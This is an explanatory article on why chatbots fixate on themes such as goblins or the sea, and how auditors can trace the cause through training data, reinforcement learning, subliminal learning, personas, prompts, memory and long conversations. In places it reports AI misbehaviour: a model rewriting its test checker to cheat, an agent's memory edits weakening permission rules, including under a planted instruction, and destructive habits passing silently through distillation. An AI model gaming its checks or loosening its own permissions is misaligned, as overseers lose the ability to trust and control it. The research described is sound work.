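Themes are also hard to trace because many examples may teach the same thing. If 1,000 training examples contain goblins, removing any one of them will hardly change the model, so each may get a low score even though together they caused the habit. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns of this weakness. The paper checked its own influence scores by training 270 models with different groups of data removed, which was feasible only because each model had just 67 million weights.

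*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) replaces the single response with a direction inside the model that represents a concept. An auditor could use a direction for nautical imagery in general, so that the results depend less on the wording of one sentence. In tests on fine-tuned models, the method performed about as well as standard influence functions, and some versions took much less computation.

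### Retraining without the suspect data

Suppose the developer of the bookkeeping assistant finds 500 fine-tuning examples with nautical imagery. Retraining without them might reduce the assistant's unrequested rate from 3% to 0.4%. To be sure that the imagery was responsible, the developer should also train a version without 500 randomly chosen examples. If that version's rate also falls to 0.4%, removing the nautical examples had no more effect than removing random ones.

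Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a successful test of this kind on a habit nobody had planted. After preference training, OLMo 2 7B began complying with some harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers measured how the model's internal state differed between its responses before and after that training. They then looked for preference pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses differed in the same way.

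Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the harmful responses by 63%, and swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on the highest-ranked pairs reduced them by 78%. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and removing those from the four worst models reduced the harmful responses by 84%. A record of which model wrote each example was therefore at least as useful as the ranking. The ranking cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model judge every pair.

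Rosser and Lee got much less encouraging results in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and examined seven behaviours, including giving both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. This rarely worked better than removing examples at random, except for refusals.

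The methods could work. When Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, it gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of test questions. Removing 6,000 examples at random reduced this to 13.9%, while removing the 6,000 that a language model picked reduced it to zero. Removing examples picked by an influence method reduced it only to 12.2%. The bad examples came from a single, narrow source, whereas ordinary assistant habits may come from many.

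"Your feelings are valid" is the closest of the seven to a verbal tic. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained similar wording, yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the phrase less common. This failure is slightly less serious than it looks, because the language model that ranked the examples was instructed to ignore their topic and look for indirect influences, so some examples of the phrase may have stayed in the data. Deleting every example with the phrase would have been a more direct test.

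Goodfire's success and the one clear success on OLMo 3's ordinary behaviours both concerned when a model refuses requests. Neither study managed to remove a habit of speech, so it is uncertain how well their methods would work on a theme that nobody had planted, such as goblins or lighthouses.

One of Rosser and Lee's apparent successes was also misleading, because the retrained model that mentioned ethical frameworks less often had failed to learn to behave like an assistant and scored low on every other behaviour. A developer who retrains a persona should check that it still answers questions properly and in character before concluding that the suspect data caused the theme.

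Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had already learned most of these habits in mid-training, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the behaviours. When they started from a version of the model without mid-training, removing the suspect examples worked somewhat better, especially for the phrase about feelings. If they are right, an audit of a persona's fine-tuning data can miss the source, and the search has to extend to the base model's training data. A company that builds its characters on another developer's model, as Latitude did, may not have access to that data.

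## How training spreads a theme: controlled experiments

Lighthouses were rare in OLMo's training data, yet about half of the stories in Hamilton and Mimno's study mentioned one. A search of the data can't fully explain this, because the result also depends on how training affects the themes in the data. Researchers have studied this effect mathematically and by training small models on known data.

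### How a small reward advantage multiplies

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, so that training maximises:

**average reward − β × average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability)**

Both averages cover the responses that the trained model writes, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Once training has found the best balance for a prompt, moving a little probability from one response, B, to another, A, no longer helps. The reward gained by the move must therefore equal the penalty it adds:

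**reward of A − reward of B = β × [ln(new A ÷ old A) − ln(new B ÷ old B)]**

Here "new A" and "old A" are the probabilities of A after and before training. Suppose that all responses with a theme earn one score and all those without it earn a slightly lower one. Dividing by β and removing the logarithms then gives:

**new odds of the theme = old odds × e^(reward advantage ÷ β)**

In an invented example, a theme appears in 0.1% of responses and the reward advantage is three times β. Training multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, so they rise from 1 to 999 to about 20 to 999, and the theme appears in about 2% of responses. An auditor who sampled 30 responses would still miss the theme more than half the time. If the developer starts the next model from this one and uses the same reward, the odds increase 20-fold again and the theme reaches about 29%. A third round would bring it to 89%.

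GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress how sensitive this is to a weak penalty. If the penalty weight β is 0.001, as in one of their examples, a reward advantage of 0.01 would take the theme from 0.1% to 96% in a single round.

The example assumes that training reaches the ideal balance, that the second round measures the penalty from the new model, and that the theme has the same advantage everywhere. The last assumption is the least realistic. If the ratio were 6 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, the average would still be 3, but the theme would reach 29% on the first half and about 14% overall. A theme can spread widely because it has a large advantage in a few kinds of conversation.

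Many developers leave out the explicit penalty. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, still consider the formula a reasonable approximation, because training begins at the starting model and usually stops before the model has changed much. However, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the penalty is weak, real training tends to settle on a few high-scoring responses instead of the ideal mixture. The formula is better at explaining why small advantages matter than at predicting how common a theme will become. For instance, the 40-fold rise in goblins under Nerdy would need a ratio of about 3.7 if goblins were rare and one round of training produced the whole increase, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

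### Why a theme scores higher

In the ideal result, two responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. This kind of training will therefore spread a theme only if responses that contain it tend to get higher rewards.

One possible source is people's taste for the familiar, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read. They model a rater's score like this:

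**score = true quality + α × ln(probability under the base model) + noise**

If α (alpha) is positive, raters favour text to which the base model assigns a high probability, even when it is no better. To measure α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical response tended to be rated more helpful, with an α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. However, matching responses on correctness doesn't fully control for quality, because the more typical response may also be clearer, which is a good reason to prefer it.

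When the score includes this bias, the ideal result for responses of equal true quality becomes:

**new probability is proportional to (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α ÷ β**

Any γ (gamma) above 1 makes the favourites more dominant. Suppose a base model sets 5% of its stories in a lighthouse and 1% in each of 95 other places, all equally good. If γ is 3, the lighthouse's share rises to 57%. A setting can therefore be rare in the training data and still take over, provided it was already the most common answer to that particular request. (The measured values of α can't go straight into this formula, because they come from the likelihood per token and the formula uses that of the whole response.)

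The other settings remain in the model. When the researchers asked for several responses, each with a probability, instead of one, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

Typicality bias is a poor explanation for the goblins. Goblins are unusual in an answer about tax law, so a preference for familiar text should have made them rarer.

It is also unclear which stage of training reduces a model's diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a comparison in which some model families lost more diversity during supervised fine-tuning. It also notes that models are sometimes more diverse than the text they should match.

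Training can also spread a theme when a scoring model rewards a surface feature in place of the quality the developer wants. If the playful examples that shaped the scorer often featured odd creatures, it might reward the creatures themselves. The Nerdy reward is the obvious candidate, although OpenAI's comparison couldn't separate the effect of goblins on the score from the effect of the playfulness around them.

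*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) shows how remote such a feature can be from what the scorer prefers. A small model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The judge was a copy of the same model, prompted or trained to love one animal, such as elephants. The rules kept animal names out of the lists, but judges still favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. They also favoured larger or smaller numbers, depending on the animal.

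After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi compared each model with another whose judge loved a different animal. In 17 of the 48 versions of the experiment, the model had clearly shifted towards its own judge's animal. When they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, the effect disappeared. The shifts were very small. Kim and Choi give the example of one that changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. Several shifts had no measurable effect on which animal the model chose when asked. Real scorers may have much stronger accidental preferences, but the experiment doesn't show this.

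A model that learns from its own outputs can lose variety even when the answers it favours are no better than the rest. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied self-distillation, a method in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives one of the model's correct answers, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher is more likely to receive a common kind of answer, and it then gives higher probabilities to similar answers. In a simple simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, reinforcement learning with a penalty kept both groups, while self-distillation collapsed onto whichever group the model had slightly favoured at the start. This resembles the feedback loop that OpenAI suspects, though OpenAI describes a process that reuses responses as ordinary fine-tuning examples.

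### When a habit stays with one persona

The odds formula applies to one prompt at a time, so it can't predict whether a habit rewarded under one persona will appear under another. *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, published in October 2026, proposes that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, influences all its other characters. Training under a persona close to the default should therefore change what the characters share and spread the habit to them, while a habit trained under a distant persona should stay mostly within that persona.

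The researchers fine-tuned 120 models, one for every combination of two starting models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B), four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, approving users' arithmetic, cheating on programming tests and reasoning briefly. To create the goblin training data, the researchers had Qwen answer 10,000 ordinary questions with an instruction to always include the word "goblin", and kept the answers that did. They then trained each goblin model on these answers with one of the 15 system prompts. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", an angel persona, an amnesiac persona and the opening line of ChatGPT's Nerdy prompt.

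The researchers tested every model under its training prompt and under the others, and measured how well the habit stayed in place:

**narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts**

The researchers measured how close a prompt was to the default by comparing persona vectors, lists of numbers that represent the character a prompt brings out. To calculate a prompt's vector, they gave the model 10,000 web texts under that prompt, recorded its internal state just before each reply and averaged the results. They then measured the angle between this vector and the default's. They did this before fine-tuning, so a developer could in principle use the angle as a warning.

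Habits learned under personas more distant from the default tended to be narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounted for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. The abstract says narrowness rises with similarity to the default, but the results show the reverse. When the researchers used only the rank order of the prompts, the correlations fell to 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may have contributed to the higher figures.

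A theme can spread much more widely when the persona used in training is close to the default. Llama was trained to mention goblins using examples that all had the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the other prompts.

Another experiment suggests that a model's training history also matters. The researchers trained the model on goblins first under the default persona and then under one of three other prompts. The table shows the average results.

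| Goblin training | Rate under the later training prompt | Rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default persona only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| One of three other prompts only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default persona, then the other prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Narrowness fell from 63.5 points without the earlier training to 4.8 with it. The change during the later training is better evidence that the earlier training removed a barrier between personas, because the earlier training had already spread goblins by itself. The later training raised the rate by 32.6 points under its own prompt and by 21.6 under other prompts, so about two thirds of the increase reached other personas, compared with almost none without the earlier training. Goblin training under the default also reduced the narrowness of a later habit of approving users' arithmetic, from 20.7 to 7.4.

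The researchers also moved a persona directly towards the default. They trained the model, under the prompt with Nerdy's opening line, to respond to 8,000 web texts as the default persona would. This reduced the distance between the two personas from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught the model to cheat on programming tests under this prompt, the narrowness was −0.1, compared with 18.5 without the earlier training. For goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so something other than distance must have kept them mostly confined to the prompt. One possible reason is that Qwen had written the training answers under the same playful prompt, so their style still matched that character.

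Other research supports the idea of a shared core. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare Gemma 3 4B's internal features when it spoke as the Assistant, played a character or wrote a story. The characters, which included a janitor and a dog, kept many of the Assistant's features and added their own. At the middle of the three depths studied, the Assistant shared 44 of the selected features with the role-play characters but only 7 with the stories. A habit may therefore pass more easily between a chatbot and a companion character than between a chatbot and the people in a game narrator's stories. But shared features alone don't show that changing one character will change another.

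### Do ChatGPT's goblins fit?

ChatGPT's goblins don't fit the simplest version of this theory well. Nerdy was a distinctive personality, and in the experiment, the goblin habit learned under its opening line mostly stayed with that line. Under the theory, the habit should also have stayed mostly with Nerdy in ChatGPT.

Part of the conflict comes from how each side measured the spread. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. If tenfold rises brought the rates to 10% with the prompt and 0.1% without it, the narrowness, or difference between the two rates, would be 9.9 points, and the habit would look well contained. The tenfold rise without the prompt would barely affect this figure, but users of a service as large as ChatGPT could notice it. The odds formula would also produce a roughly equal proportional rise if training had changed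 the theme's log-odds by the same amount under every prompt.

The two-stage experiment suggests another explanation. Some users reported goblins well before GPT-5.1. If they were right, the default persona already had a weak form of the habit when the Nerdy training began, so the training's effect could have spread more easily. Or OpenAI may have reused Nerdy responses as training examples for other personalities, which would explain the spread without a theory of personas.

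Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose about eightfold under ChatGPT's Quirky personality but only 1.6-fold under Default, so a shared default persona doesn't seem to explain the rise across personalities. Similarity to Nerdy seems to have mattered more than similarity to the default, although a playful style also leaves more room for metaphors. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* averages over all the other prompts in its main analysis, so it doesn't test whether a habit spreads first to the most similar personas.

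No one outside the companies knows whether these results hold at commercial scale. The models in the experiments had about 4 and 8 billion weights, and the goblin models learned from thousands of examples that all contained a goblin. Goblins were rarer in ChatGPT's case, and the habit grew through reinforcement learning, alongside training for many other purposes. OpenAI could calculate a persona vector for each of its personalities before the next round of training, then check whether the distances between the vectors predicted where new habits appeared.

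### Holding the default persona in place

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* also proposes a remedy, persona-preserving regularisation. While the model learns a behaviour under one prompt, training penalises it for changing its responses under the default prompt:

**total loss = loss on the new behaviour + penalty for changed responses under the default prompt**

The researchers tried this with goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the prompt from which the habit had spread most easily. In Llama, the rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%. The results for Qwen were similar. Mixing the original model's own default responses into the training data worked about as well and may be simpler for developers.

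In a reinforcement learning test, Qwen could earn full marks on programming problems by rewriting the function that checked its answers. Without the remedy, it cheated in 42% to 55% of its responses, depending on the prompt. The remedy reduced the rate to at most 0.2% and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. A standard penalty for diverging from the starting model also stopped the cheating, but lost most of the improvement.

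The cheating disappeared even under the prompt used for training. That is ideal for cheating but might be a problem for a personality, since a developer who rewards playfulness under one prompt wants it to remain under that prompt. The researchers did not test this form of training on a personality. Their fine-tuning results are more encouraging, because the goblins remained under the training prompt.

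### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

Deleting every example that mentions a goblin may not stop a model from learning a preference for goblins if a model with that preference wrote the remaining examples. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt telling it to love an animal, then continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers and separators. A "student", usually a copy of the same model without the prompt, learns to imitate those outputs. The researchers then ask the student to name its favourite animal.

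*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original study, when a teacher model preferred owls, student models trained on its numbers chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. A proposed explanation is that teacher and student start with the same weights. The prompt or training that gives the teacher its preference also slightly changes which numbers it chooses, and a student that learns to reproduce those choices becomes more like the teacher in other ways too.

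Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are closer to a chatbot's training data. GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to love an animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words linked to the animal. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano then trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases. Its preference for that animal rose by 19.1 points for dolphins and 11.1 points for eagles, compared with a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the effect for owls could have been due to chance.

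Students picked up the preference even from sentences that contradicted it. When dolphin-loving teachers paraphrased insults about dolphins, their students liked dolphins 18.1 points more. Neutral teachers paraphrasing the same insults had no clear effect, so the repeated mentions of dolphins did not cause the preference.

Later studies found similar effects in other settings. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), training on numbers from an unrelated visual task raised the preference for one animal from 30.5% to 40.4%, though the size of the effect varied by animal and model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that student models picked up a teacher model's preferences between demographic groups from answers to questions that did not call for opinions.

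### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA, the training method most of these experiments use. LoRA trains a small adapter instead of all the model's weights. They found that the effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. At one adapter size, students trained and tested with Qwen's usual prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers about their favourite animal, compared with 8.9% before training. When they were tested without the prompt, the figure was 12.9%. This is another reason to test a companion character with its usual prompt.

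In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect even when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found that the teacher and student needn't be the same model. The table shows some of their results with number sequences. A run counts as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every comparison student did.

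| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The same-model result is the most relevant to a company that uses one version of its chatbot to write examples for the next, especially if both versions share a base model. The results for different models are statistically solid but small, and some of the largest came after so much training that the students' language had deteriorated. Most of the detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million weights.

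For an audit of themes, the biggest limitation of these experiments is that they test stated preferences. A student may name owls as its favourite animal but never mention them in an answer about invoices. Tang and colleagues found that the effect was much stronger when a prompt asked about preferences than in unrelated contexts. The experiments therefore show that a model can pass on a preference to a related model through unrelated data, but they are much weaker evidence that it can pass on a fixation in the same way.

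### What a keyword filter misses

A keyword filter is still worth using, because examples that mention goblins can directly teach a model to mention them. But examples that pass the filter aren't necessarily harmless, and reading them may not reveal the problem. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers added a second model to look for traces of a destructive habit that their keywords had missed. It removed one of 1,200 records. The student models still picked up the habit, at an average rate of 41.8%, compared with 35.5% before the second check was added. The increase is probably noise, since results varied greatly between training runs.

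Blocking the hidden signal itself is also difficult. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had begun a sequence with each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so no single statistical check would work for every model. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that fixing the number values that carried a preference did not remove the teacher's influence. Students of a teacher that preferred ravens became more inclined towards snails, the other animal in the comparison.

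Training may pass on the subject itself, whatever the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect depended mostly on the concept, such as cats, and hardly on whether the teacher loved or hated it. Kim and Choi found a weaker version of this. Judges told to hate an animal mostly kept the same bias towards large or small numbers, and in three of six tests they still shifted the student towards the animal. A prompt that bans a word, as OpenAI's Codex prompt bans goblins, might therefore leave a trace of that word in any training examples the model writes, although none of these studies tested a ban.

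Filtering text can also miss signals that the text doesn't contain. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The student can therefore learn that the teacher gives "goblin" a high probability even if neither model writes the word. Tang and colleagues screened animal words out of the text and found that the teacher's preferences still passed to the student. When they also removed 43 animal-name tokens from the probabilities, the effect fell sharply, but some of it remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

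If the developer has recorded which model wrote each example, it can test that model for unwanted traits, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. For the bookkeeping assistant, the developer could also train two copies of the next version on filtered answers to the same questions. One copy would learn from the assistant that keeps mentioning the sea, the other from an earlier version that doesn't. If the first copy mentioned the sea more often in answers about payroll and invoices, the filter would have missed something that passed on the habit.

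## Themes that come from the prompt, memory or a long conversation

The bookkeeping assistant may keep mentioning the sea because of a line in its character description, or because of notes it saved about the users who complained. A theme can also build up within one long conversation. None of these causes changes the model's weights, so they can be fixed quickly, and retraining the model would waste money. An auditor can tell them apart by sending the same neutral questions and removing one possible cause at a time.

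| Step | What stays the same | If the theme disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new conversation | Memory, prompt and model | It came from the earlier messages |
| Switch memory off as well | Prompt and model | It came from saved notes |
| Delete the suspect line of the prompt as well | Model | It depended on that line |

If a theme still appears after all three steps, it probably comes from training or from a hidden part of the prompt that an outsider can't delete. Each step needs enough responses to rule out chance, about 100 if the sea came up in 3% of responses.

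### One trait that colours every reply

*Feedback on Context Over-indexing and Character Caricaturization in Roleplay Scenarios*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, describes a role-play in which a user told the model they were an F-16 pilot. For the next 50 messages, the model used words such as "sortie", "Mach" and "radar" in almost every sentence. The user had the same problem after making a character a heart surgeon, and complained that a profession should not become "a constant source of metaphors".

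A writer experimenting with role-play prompts had a similar experience with a character from an unfinished story. The character's 300-word description mentioned that she was half French, and she brought up wine and cheese in her first reply. The writer thinks 300 words are too few to define a person, so the model fills the gaps with stereotypes. When the prompt included the full text of the story, the character responded convincingly even in situations far from the plot. Some Character.AI characters were convincing with descriptions of similar length, which the writer attributes to what the model had learned about them in training, mainly from fan fiction.

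The auditor can test whether a theme comes from a trait in the prompt by changing only that trait. If a pilot character keeps mentioning radar, but mentions scalpels instead when the prompt makes the character a surgeon, the imagery comes from the profession.

If deleting a line from the prompt removes a theme, the theme depends on that line, but the line might not have the same effect on another model. ChatGPT mentioned goblins most often under the Nerdy prompt, but training had created the connection between the two. Running the prompt on a second model helps to show whether a theme comes from the prompt alone or also depends on the first model's training. In an invented example, the bookkeeping assistant's description says that it grew up in a fishing village.

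| Share of answers that mention the sea | With the village | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 3% | 0.3% |
| Earlier version | 2.8% | 0.3% |

The line has nearly the same effect on both versions, so the developer should rewrite it. If the earlier version had mentioned the sea in only 0.4% of answers with the village, the newer model's training would be the more likely cause, and the next character with a coastal childhood might well have the same problem.

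### Grok's remarks about South Africa

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. The Associated Press reported that when Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked Grok whether it was true, Grok replied with an answer about South Africa.

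xAI explained in a statement the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. By then the remarks had largely stopped. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

The speed fits xAI's explanation, because training a new model takes much longer than editing a prompt. But a company can also swap one finished model for another overnight, so the speed doesn't prove the explanation. xAI's statement did not quote the changed instruction. Outsiders could have checked the explanation by sending the same questions through the developer interface, where the prompt for X doesn't apply.

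The platform's instructions called for a response about a political topic, but presumably not in reply to a picture of a dog. On the narrow reading, the remarks were therefore unrequested, and the prompt had caused a fixation overnight.

A prompt can also lead to a theme without naming it. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic posts. The part of its prompt that xAI later published told it to be "maximally based", a term of praise in right-wing internet culture. The writer with the half-French character gave this text to a base version of Llama 3.1, together with sample dialogues modelled on replies to one of Elon Musk's posts. The writer called the assistant "Grak" so that the model would not draw on what it had seen about Grok in training. The model still gave similar answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the prompt would have been enough alone.

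### Notes that bring a theme back

A chatbot with memory saves information about its users and adds some of it to the model's input in later conversations. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) asked models the same questions with and without memory, which is the right way to test whether memory causes a theme. Of the 1,700 questions, 318 had nothing to do with the user's known interests, so any personal reference in the answers was out of place. A language model scored the answers, and a score of 100 meant they contained no unnecessary personal references.

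| Model | No memory | Simple retrieval of past messages | Worst of three more elaborate memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 69.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.9 | 73.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 70.9 | 26.9 |

The scores are not rates, so a score of 38 doesn't mean 62% of the answers contained an unwanted reference. But only the memory changed, so it must have caused the drop. The memory systems retrieved notes even when none were relevant. After adjusting for length, the models gave these notes, on average, more than twice as much attention as they gave the question. Attention is the weight a model puts on each part of its input.

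Hu and colleagues also asked varied questions about each of a user's interests and measured how much the answers resembled one another:

**variety = 1 − average similarity between pairs of answers**

Memory reduced variety for every model. With the two Qwen models, simple retrieval led to the most repetition, although it had done best on the unrelated questions. So a memory system that seldom brings up a user's hobby at the wrong time may still produce much the same remarks whenever the hobby is relevant.

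A note in memory can cause a theme without being a request for it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes Sichuan food, which is irrelevant when they check the weather but may be useful when they order a meal. A note that they are vegetarian, however, should always affect the order. An auditor could likewise count the note about Sichuan food as an invitation in a conversation about dinner but not in one about the weather. Some misplaced references are worse than annoying. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) warns against a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in facial cosmetic surgery.

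Memory can also turn a single request into a permanent rule. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, simulated ordinary 24-turn chats with OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its long-term memory in text files. They compared the files before and after each chat and looked for three risks: weaker rules about asking permission, wider use of tools, and action without the usual checks. They rated each risk from 0 to 3 and calculated:

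**score for a changed file = weight of the file × average of the three ratings**

Core files, such as the main memory file, had a weight of 3, so each could score at most 9. Xu and colleagues then added up the scores of all the changed files. The ordinary chats scored between 3.9 and 6.7 on average, depending on the model. Versions with a planted malicious instruction scored between 3.7 and 7.1, so the instruction made little difference. Chats based on real conversations scored lower but still led to some risky changes.

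The study measured permissions and autonomy, not themes, but a theme could become permanent in the same way. If a user laughs at one joke about the sea, the bookkeeping assistant might save a note that the user enjoys nautical humour, and later chats would begin with that note in the input. Deleting the note would help only until the assistant wrote another, so the auditor should check the memory again after a few more conversations.

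Xu and colleagues also tested a defence in which other models review each change to the memory and undo the risky ones. This defence reduced the scores almost to zero but also undid about half of the harmless changes. For themes, showing users the notes and letting them decide would probably work better.

### Characters that fade and characters that drift

A long conversation can weaken a character's habits as well as create new ones. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. According to a judge model, the replies gradually lost the character's style and knowledge. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire also shifted from the character's traits towards those of the same model with no character.

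The models still had the character description, because it was in the system prompt and even the longest conversations filled less than three quarters of the context window. The characters faded more in conversations made up of practical requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe, than in interviews about the character's life.

To save money, the researchers cut each long conversation at ten points, from start to end, and asked the same test questions at each point. An auditor could use this method to measure how a theme changes as a conversation gets longer. If the bookkeeping assistant's mentions of the sea fell from 3% to 0.5% over 100 rounds, they would probably come from the character. If they rose, the auditor should repeat the test without the character description. A similar final rate in that test would suggest that the model was returning to its default habits.

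The default character can drift too. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer questions as 275 characters and recorded the models' internal states. They then defined a direction inside each model:

**Assistant Axis = average state as the default Assistant − average state as other characters**

The position of a reply along this direction shows how close the model is to its default character. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing. They moved furthest away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever of three models played the user.

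When the researchers artificially pushed Llama and Gemma very far from the Assistant, both began to write mystical, poetic prose. A drifting model might therefore pick up imagery that neither the user nor the character description called for.

Practical questions had the opposite effect. Qwen, playing a broker who helped with insider trading, returned to the Assistant's normal range after the user asked for enough ordinary explanations. This may also be why the vampire and HAL 9000 faded faster in conversations full of practical requests.

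The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend on the user continuing to encourage it, although the user is also responding to what the model has written. An auditor can test this by adding a few practical questions in the middle of a conversation. If the theme disappears and comes back only when the user returns to the earlier subject, the user's messages are helping to sustain it.

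The experiment used simulated users and open models with 27 to 70 billion weights, which were not the most capable models available. It also measured how far a model moved from its default character, not how often it returned to a particular theme.

### Claude in conversation with itself

Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them little except that they were free to do as they liked. According to the May 2025 system card, Anthropic's report on testing the model, 90% to 100% of these conversations soon turned to consciousness. By 30 turns, most had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence. In a sample of 200, every conversation contained the word "consciousness", on average about 96 times, and 99% contained "dance".

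Averages can be misleading here. The spiral emoji appeared about 3,000 times, an average of 15 per conversation, but 2,725 of those uses were in a single conversation. More than 80% of the conversations didn't contain it.

Anthropic hadn't intentionally trained Claude to do this. When the two copies could end the conversation, they usually stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase. Even in automated safety tests where Claude had a task or a role, about 13% of the conversations reached the spiritual phase within 50 turns.

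The theme was probably much rarer with real users. In 250,000 conversations from early testing, Anthropic found 1,787 in which Claude expressed great happiness. About 69 of these, or one in every 3,600 of the 250,000, were in a group of excited philosophical discussions of consciousness. The true rate could be higher because the search would have missed calmer discussions, but some of the users had presumably brought up the subject themselves.

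Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that a tiny bias accumulates when two copies of Claude respond to each other. Suppose a theme has a 0.1% chance of appearing in the first message, and each further message multiplies its odds by 1.2. The chance would rise to about 19% after 30 messages and 98% after 60. An auditor who tested only first replies would probably never see the theme. But when a person keeps asking about flatworm genetics, their questions bring the conversation back to that subject.

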